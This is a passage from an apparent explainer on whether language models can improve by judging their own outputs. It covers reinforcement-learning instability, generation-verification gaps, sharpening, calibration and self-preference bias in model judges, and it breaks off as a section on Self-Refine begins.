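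Sutton and Barto name three ingredients that together make such growth possible, and call them the deadly triad:

- Function approximation: the system generalises across states with shared numbers, so changing one estimate changes others.
- Bootstrapping: the target includes the system's own estimates.
- Off-policy training: the distribution of updates differs from the one that the evaluated policy would produce.

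Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example. With a separate table entry for each state, raising the first estimate would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual total reward of 0, so w would shrink. On-policy training would include the step out of the second state. If that step ends the game with no reward, its TD error is −2w. Because the second estimate is 2w, the update changes w by α × 2 × (−2w), which multiplies it by 0.6. Together, the two updates multiply w by about 0.66, so it shrinks towards zero. The original training skipped this second update, so it never used the accurate reward to correct the second state's estimate.

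The two-state example is only part of a task, but the book also gives a complete example with seven states, devised by Leemon Baird, in which the estimates diverge at any positive α. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with the same title as the textbook, attributes the problem to the lack of a fixed objective, because the target changes whenever the estimates do. Some newer TD methods follow a fixed objective and are more stable, though Sutton and Barto show one making very slow progress on Baird's example.

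A system with all three ingredients can still learn successfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) combined them and still learned many Atari video games. According to Sutton and Barto, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that on-policy learning can also diverge, so avoiding off-policy training does not guarantee stability.

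One of DQN's safeguards was to calculate targets with a frozen copy of the network and refresh that copy at intervals. This helped considerably on the games tested, but it would not fix the two-state example. With the copy at w = 10, the target stays at 19.8 and w rises towards it. Once the system refreshes the copy, the target becomes about 39.2, so the estimates still grow without limit, though more slowly.

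### Self-play and the rules of the game

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, also learns from its own play, but it trains its value estimates on real game results. It builds on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that, as Sutton and Barto explain, used no human games or guidance beyond the rules. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. One neural network produces a probability for each legal move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

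Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position and uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there, visiting promising moves more often. Suppose the network initially gives move A 60% and move B 40%, but the search finds that A soon loses a piece and makes 75 of its 100 visits to B. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 25% for A and 75% for B. The network's better first guesses make later searches stronger too.

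As in Samuel's program, the search improves on the first guess because it follows the rules and looks further ahead, but it still relies on the network's values and could be misled if they were wrong. AlphaZero corrects these values with the result of the finished game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the target is −1. A constant score could satisfy Samuel's method, but it would fail here because it would be wrong about every game with a different result. Since the target contains no value estimate, training the values does not involve bootstrapping.

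A system that learns from correct results still learns only about the games it plays. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, learned part of its betting strategy with TD learning but not through self-play. Sutton and Barto explain that Watson was so unlike a human contestant that playing itself would have led to situations that rarely occur against people. Its developers therefore trained it against simulated players based on records of nearly 300,000 clues. In simulations, its win rate rose from 61% with a hand-designed betting rule to 64% with the learned values, and to 67% when it also used live estimates of its confidence in each category.

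Learning from one's own predictions is sound when outside rewards keep correcting them and the training covers the situations that matter. A language model that grades its own essay has no outside reward, such as checkmate in chess, to correct its grade.

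## When can a model's own judgement improve it?

Even without an outside reward, a language model's grades for its own essays are useful if its better essays tend to get higher grades. Song and colleagues make this condition measurable with the generation-verification gap, which they define as

gap = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f).

Here f is the generator, and J(f) is the average quality of its outputs, or its accuracy when the questions have right answers. The evaluator gives each output a score û, which estimates its true quality u. The function w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The reweighted generator f[w(û)] produces each output with probability proportional to its old probability times its weight.

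For a single prompt, some algebra turns the definition into

gap = covariance(w, u) / average weight.

The covariance is positive when better outputs tend to get more weight, so a harsh or lenient evaluator can still help if it favours right answers over wrong ones. An evaluator that gives everything the same score produces a gap of zero.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. This is the gain on each prompt divided by the largest possible gain, averaged over prompts. If filtering raises accuracy on a prompt from 60% to 70%, the relative gap for that prompt is 10/40, or 25%.

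They name three conditions for improvement:

- The generator's outputs vary in quality, so that there is something to choose between.
- The evaluator's scores carry information about that quality.
- The update makes the model reproduce the reweighted outputs faithfully. If the trained model falls short of them by ε, it still improves by at least the gap minus ε.

### Why repeated filtering stops working

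Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its evaluator passes 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 right and 20 wrong ones pass, so 66.7% of the kept answers are right. If the trained model's new answers have that same mix and the pass rates hold, the share of kept answers that are right rises to 80% in the second round and 88.9% in the third. The ratio of right to wrong answers doubles each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, because a right answer is twice as likely to pass as a wrong one.

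But the pass rates may change, because training changes which answers the evaluator receives. If the evaluator judges each kind of answer the same way every time, the 20 wrong answers that passed are of kinds it always passes. After training, the model mostly produces the kinds of answers that passed, so the evaluator passes nearly everything in the second round and accuracy stays at about 66.7%.

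Training the generator can also change the evaluator if the two share weights. A third of the kept answers are wrong, and training on those may make the model more likely to accept wrong answers. If it then passed 90% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, the accuracy of the kept answers would fall from 66.7% to 60.9%.

Even constant pass rates can mislead if they are averages over different questions. Suppose the evaluator passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on three quarters of the questions, but 50% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones on the rest. The averages are still 80% and 40%. If every question keeps equal weight in training, accuracy changes as follows.

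| Rounds of filtering | Accuracy where the evaluator is good | Accuracy where it is misleading | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 33.8% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 20.7% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 99.98% | 6.3% | 76.6% |
| Many | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The first round matches the simple example exactly. In later rounds, accuracy stops improving on most questions but keeps falling on the others, so overall accuracy peaks and then declines. By the end, the model assigns all its probability to a wrong answer on a quarter of the questions.

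### What the measured gaps look like

Song and colleagues measured gaps in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. They used base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. In one version of the judgement, the score was the probability that the model would label an answer "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In others, the model explained its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or it compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

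With the 1-to-10 scores, the Qwen-2 models had these results on GSM8K:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (percentage points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. However, Qwen-1.5's 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than its 4-billion-parameter one, and two of the three instruction-tuned families they tested did not follow the trend. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because stronger models leave less to correct.

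They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, which is too strong as a general rule. They base this on the gap being zero or negative for nearly all ways of judging. That is broadly true of the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but the smallest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 4.6 points when it kept the 30% of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct.

When one model generated outputs and another judged them, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. This helps explain why a model doesn't automatically gain more from self-evaluation as it improves, since improvements in judging and generating have opposite effects on the gap.

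A model may be unable to check an answer even when checking is easier in principle than solving. Checking a completed large sudoku takes far less computation than solving it. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2's 72-billion-parameter model from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, and Llama-3's 70-billion-parameter model became slightly worse. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen examples of checking mathematical solutions during pre-training, but not of checking sudokus.

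They then repeated the loop of generating, judging and training on four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds on GSM8K and about four on MATH. On GSM8K, larger models did not keep improving for longer. Some of the apparent progress came from learning the answer format that the marking program expected, not from better mathematics. This made the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improve by more than the gap predicted after one round.

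The models also lost diversity. A measure called pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models answered more reliably but solved fewer questions when given many attempts. In the filtering example with two groups of questions, pass@10 would likewise fall from 99.9% to 75%.

In a further test, Song and colleagues filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the true answer key, and diversity did not fall. It fell again when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as a fixed evaluator. In this experiment, the loss occurred when an imperfect evaluator kept approving the same wrong answers, and repeated training on selected outputs was not enough to cause it.

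### A simple model of the closing gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the closing gap with two equations. The "solver" is the model giving one answer, and the "verifier" is the same model choosing among several of its own answers. They measure each by its uncertainty U, the average negative log-probability of the answers, so a lower value counts as a more capable model. If G is the solver's uncertainty minus the verifier's, the simplest version of their model is

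dU(solver)/dt = −a · G and dU(verifier)/dt = −b · G,

where t is training time and a is larger than b. Both roles improve while a gap remains, but the solver catches up, so the gap shrinks exponentially:

G(t) = G(0) · e^(−(a − b)t).

Their full version adds a constant that allows training to end with some of the gap left.

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6. If the verifier never improves (b = 0), the solver ends at 0.6. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 0.2. In this model, the solver can pass the verifier's starting level only if the verifier also improves.

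To test the equations, Sun and colleagues trained small models for ten passes through the data on answers the models had selected themselves. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty in all four settings. Although the model was given no reference answers, its accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% for GSM8K.

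They also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this added 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B compared with self-training alone. On GSM8K, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2%, only a few points above what both small models had reached without it, so it had little to add. Results varied by about 0.5 to 2.2 points depending on whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout.

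The good fit is only limited evidence for the model, because many processes that slow down as they approach a limit look exponential over ten steps. Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning it describes the curve without deriving it from how neural networks learn. The model also assumes that both roles keep improving, so it cannot produce the rise and fall of the filtering example. Uncertainty is a doubtful measure of capability, because an AI model can be very confident in a wrong answer, such as 17 × 24 = 388.

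### Sharpening

Confidence can even serve as the whole evaluation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse the case in which an output's reward is simply its log-probability under the model that produced it. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the ideal update under a KL penalty gives

new probability ∝ π(y|x) · exp(log π(y|x) / β) = π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

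With β = 1, the update squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Three completions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the updated model becomes the starting point for a second round, the probabilities move to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

Sharpening alone produces these numbers, whichever completion is right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the first completion is right, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is.

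Sharpening whole completions can even change which final answer is most likely. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through five solutions with a probability of 0.12 each, and a wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 0.4. The right answer starts with a total probability of 60%. But the wrong solution is the most probable completion, so with β = 1 the right answer falls to 31% after one round and 4% after two.

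Huang and colleagues suggest that sharpening might help because models contain "hidden knowledge", meaning that a model's most probable completion is often good but hard to find. Suppose a completion's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.3. After B there is only one ending, so that answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is computationally intractable in the worst case.

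Training can do the search for a high-probability completion in advance. The model samples many completions for each prompt, a program keeps the one the model rates most probable, and fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to produce it. If training raises the best completion's probability above one half, greedy decoding will find it.

The cost depends on how often the best completion turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely completion. If that probability is 0.05 on every prompt, C is 20, and the completion appears about once in 20 samples. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples completions and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to

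C · log|Π| / ε²,

where |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses among and ε is the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail. Sampling and fine-tuning as described comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual completions can need far fewer samples, but only if the candidate models have additional mathematical structure.

Huang and colleagues separately tested whether probable completions are good ones, since none of this shows that they are. They sampled up to 50 completions per prompt on mathematics, logic and science questions and kept the most probable. This beat ordinary random sampling in every combination of model and task, and often beat greedy decoding. Right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones throughout. But accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was poor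 at the task or because choosing the most probable completion favoured short answers that skipped the necessary reasoning.

Fine-tuning on the selected completions raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 19% on MATH, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version of each model saved during training, which a developer could not have identified without an answer key.

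### What repeated self-rewarding guarantees

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round in which the reward comes from the original model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies many rounds, each with rewards from the latest model. Its central quantity is the policy condition number κ, the coverage coefficient calculated for the current model. If a model gives its most likely completion a probability of one half on every prompt, κ is 2. Long answers can make κ very large. If the most likely completion for a prompt has 200 tokens, each with a probability of at most 0.97, κ for that prompt is at least 442.

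Their first theorem concerns a single round with n training samples. It counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its own most likely completion a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems, the failure rate is at least about

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number. If κ₀ is 100 and n is 10,000, κ₀/n has a square root of 0.1. If κ₀ is also 10,000, it is 1, and one round can't be relied on. This is a worst-case result. It shows that some problems with a large κ₀ defeat every method, not that every uncertain model will fail.

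The second theorem covers T rounds. It puts an upper limit on the share of prompts for which the final model gives its most likely completion a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

[1/(γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most likely completion on any prompt, and γ measures how much more likely that completion remains than the second most likely one. The starting model appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model and that this explains why it works in practice.

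This is less impressive because the definition of c includes the starting model. κ₀ is an average of 1/probability for that model, so it can never exceed 1/c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and its disappearance can at most halve the limit. For example, with n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ at its maximum of 100, the second bracket is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never drops below 10.

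The theorem also assumes much of the stability it is meant to explain. The minimum confidence c and the lead γ must stay above zero in every round, and training must be able to reach the ideal updated model. If a model became extremely unsure on even one prompt, c would be close to zero and the limit would guarantee very little.

Most importantly, the theorem guarantees self-consistency, not correctness. Its "optimal" response is the one the model itself finds most likely. A model that always answers 388 to 17 × 24 (the correct answer is 408) has a κ of 1 for that prompt and meets the theorem's standard. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit "an external true preference" and describe the later ones as efficient statistical learning. But the reward in the later rounds is still the model's own log-probability, so they add no information about which answers are true.

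### What can a model gain without new data?

Information theory seems to leave no room for self-improvement. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, X everything the model has learned from, and Y anything it computes from X without further input. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However long a model reflects, its conclusions cannot contain more information about M than its sources did.

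A model cannot learn the result of an unrecorded coin toss by judging its own outputs. The same is true of a football match played after its training data ended, so it has to get the result from an outside source. If the model gives the home team a 60% chance of having won, two rounds of sharpening with β = 1 raise this to about 84%, although the model has learned nothing about the match.

Factoring is different because it is useful even though it adds no information in the sense of the inequality. The number 8,633 already determines its factors, 89 and 97, but working them out still helps anyone who didn't know them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction between making existing information more accessible and adding new information. More computation can do the first without violating the inequality, but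 adding information requires new observations.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the classical measures are a poor guide here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would immediately see every consequence of a set of facts. The paper proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power, such as a real model, can learn. Under this measure, computation can create information. For example, the rules of chess determine which moves are best, but AlphaZero, which was given the rules, still needed a great deal of practice to play well.

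A language model's own judgement can therefore help when the model has already learned something but applies it unreliably. A model that carries digits correctly in most of its calculations can learn to do so almost every time. But if it has never encountered the answer to a trivia question, it also lacks the fact it needs to check its guess, and Song and colleagues found almost no gap on such questions.

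Sampling many answers from a model gives a rough idea of how much knowledge it has but doesn't use. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 50 samples almost always included at least one right answer. This suggests that a better evaluator could improve results considerably, though some of those right answers are due to chance. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 50 random guesses are almost certain to include the right one.

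It is harder to tell when a loop has nothing more to extract. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, train a small language model on the text from one round and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. If the difference is near zero, the new round has added little. On R-Zero, a system that writes its own questions and labels them by majority vote, the measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. They propose stopping once it stays low for two rounds in a row. However, new mistakes can also raise the measure, so a high value is not evidence that the model is still improving.

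## How accurately do language models judge their own work?

To judge its own work accurately, a language model must estimate how likely an answer is to be right, tell right answers from wrong ones, and find where a wrong answer goes wrong. These are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Three abilities and their measures

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which six are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the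 ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets that would win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

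A model can be perfectly calibrated without any discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. A model can also discriminate well while being badly overconfident. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, a filter set at 97% would keep all the right answers and remove all the wrong ones. Self-training by filtering therefore depends more on discrimination, while someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer needs calibration.

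To test whether a model can locate errors, researchers typically give it a flawed solution and check whether it names the first wrong step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) used this test and summarised the result in their title, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. Earlier work on calibration was more encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

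More recent results depend heavily on the task. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna on a set of rheumatology questions. Microsoft-Decision-1 was much more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331. But its AUROC was 0.811, which means it still gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about four times in five.

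Calibration was far worse on unsolved problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's predicted chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. The predictions averaged 61.7% across 87 conjectures, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%).

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
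| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The study also reports a Brier score of 0.351 for the model. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better, and a constant estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. According to the study, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 6 of the 26 conjectures to which it gave at least a 70% chance, compared with 3 of the other 61, so its estimates could help someone decide which to try first.

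These AUROCs compare answers to different questions. A model may be less confident on hard questions without being able to tell which of its eight answers to one question is right. A good AUROC across questions therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is useful for self-training that chooses among several answers to the same question.

### Errors in a model's own text

Models can also miss errors in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on identical errors placed in one or the other, and calls the shortfall in corrections in the model's own text the "self-correction blind spot". This shortfall averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering.

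The models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of these errors, since they fixed them in the user's text. Adding a word such as "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that the models' training data contained too few examples of writers correcting their own mistakes.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a model makes on its own. The test includes only genuine mistakes that the model has already left uncorrected, so it can only measure how many of them the model catches when they are presented as someone else's. The average is also weak evidence about current frontier models, which usually do reason before answering.

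*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the text looks like anyone else's. The paper does not measure the blind spot directly, so it can't confirm that avoiding the blind spot is why a new session might help.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Song and colleagues found almost no generation-verification gap on trivia questions. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap for facts, but only during part of the learning process.

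The researchers invented 150 facts in six areas, including medicine and politics, to control how often a model had seen each one. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. To test this one, they asked the models what the cure was, whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether a wrong candidate was the cure. None of the test questions appeared in training.

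All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model might accept Hoibalbali as the cure and reject the wrong candidate, but fail to name the cure itself. This gap generally closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but it never closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell steadily, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

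Further training on unrelated facts reopened or widened the gap, because the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but lost the ability to verify them more slowly. When Davidson and colleagues instead trained the models on a new answer to an old question, without indicating that the old answer was wrong, the models produced the new answer but accepted both. A model in this state would approve outdated answers if it were used as an evaluator.

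Davidson and colleagues found similar stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 by testing them on stock-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If those verdicts are independent, when judging a right score and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, both 10% of the time, neither 18% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time.

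This probably overstates how well a model can check its own answers. The researchers supplied the incorrect answers, whereas a model already rates its own incorrect answers as likely, so it may find them harder to reject. That could help explain why the gap was much smaller in Song and colleagues' study, where models judged their own answers.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference bias is an evaluator's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Preferring its own outputs does not by itself show bias, because they may be better. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, model B answers 50% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A alone is right on 45% of the questions, and B alone is right on 5%. When only one answer is right, a perfect judge would therefore choose A's nine times out of ten, even if that judge were A itself.

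Researchers therefore look at comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse. A judge that picks its own answer in these cases is wrong, but not necessarily biased, because a judge that answered a question wrongly may be bad at evaluating any answer to it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for measuring self-preference. When the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and asked the judge again. If the judge gives its own answer a 40% chance of being better and the other model's answer 35%, only the extra five percentage points can count as self-preference.

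They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The table gives a few of their results. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and the CNN data contains news summaries.

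| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Because the substitute answers might have been better or worse than the judge's own, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer, and again with substitutes from models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent, though less precise. Some self-preference remained after the control, especially among the larger Qwen models.

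This is strong evidence that earlier studies overstated self-preference, but it doesn't make self-evaluation safe for training. If a judge approves its own wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake even if the judge would have approved the same answer from another model, so the middle column of the table matters more than the last one for a closed loop.

Language models can also be biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. From the rate at which each judge chose its own answers, they subtracted the rate at which it chose comparable answers by other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against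 a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against 42.2%. However, two other language models decided which answers were equally good, so if they overrated Claude's answers, Claude may have been right to prefer the alternatives.

### Grading against a checklist

A rubric splits an evaluation into yes-or-no criteria, which should leave less room for bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. They measured how often each judge passed a criterion that an output had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

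On IFEval, which tests instructions such as "no commas", only two judges were reliably more likely to overlook a failure in their own output than in an unrelated model's. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test, eight were. GPT-5 was 20.15 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's.

This is probably partly because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with three similarly capable models, one at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5's ratios were still between 5.5 and 12.3. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when writing code and when checking it, so these ratios don't necessarily show favouritism.

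They also tested models on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations on more subjective criteria. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model 10.9 points too high. The reference scores came from a majority vote of five language models, not from doctors, so these figures measure disagreement with other models rather than confirmed errors.

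### Length, familiarity and authorship

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference increased with output length on HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, perhaps because longer outputs are harder to check. They also used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, to test whether self-preference is just a preference for familiar text. If so, the self-preference ratio should be 1 among equally familiar outputs. In the most familiar quarter of outputs, it was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench.

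Self-recognition was more strongly associated with the bias. When nine open models guessed which outputs were their own, their overall ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for the outputs they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because the outputs a model recognises may also be those that most closely follow its usual approach, including its usual mistakes.

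*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. But nearly every other judge also liked the selections made by Kimi K2.6, which had the largest preference for its own. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of just 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They also found no significant average bias when they analyzed all ten judges and allowed the effect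 to vary between them, although individual judges differed considerably.

Labels saying who made a selection had a much clearer effect. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Six judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

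In a smaller test, labeling research proposals as the judge model's own raised their overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores by about 0.1. Because the label changed the scores of identical proposals, developers have good reason to leave authorship out of evaluation prompts.

### When a model's self-judgement is reliable

Models are most accurate on narrow questions about material they have learned well. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of LiveCodeBench criteria, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were both over 90% accurate on stock-index prices. But a model can have high overall accuracy and still be bad at spotting its own mistakes. GPT-5's code passed about 94% of the tests, so an evaluator that approved everything would be about 94% accurate on that code without catching any errors. A developer who plans to train on self-evaluations should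 therefore measure how often the model approves its own wrong answers.

Models judge their own work much less reliably when it involves facts that they have rarely seen or that have changed, problems at the limit of their ability, or subjective criteria. On HealthBench, criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. GPT-5's self-preference ratio on IFEval was 1.71 with low reasoning effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high, and the uncertainty in each figure was larger than the differences between them. Davidson and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve fact-checking overall.

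Adding other judges helps more. In Pombal and colleagues' LiveCodeBench tests, a majority vote of five models from different developers reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. But the five judges tended to overlook the same failures, since they agreed more often than chance would predict even on criteria that every output had failed. Davidson and colleagues found the same problem with questions about stock-index prices, which GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 both failed more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

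## Does criticising and revising an answer make it better?

A model that misses many of its own mistakes can still improve its answers overall by revising them, as long as it fixes more answers than it makes worse. Two well-known 2023 papers on revision methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, reported large gains, but some of those gains depended on information from outside the model.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

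Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single language model to write, criticise and rewrite:

1. The model writes a first answer.
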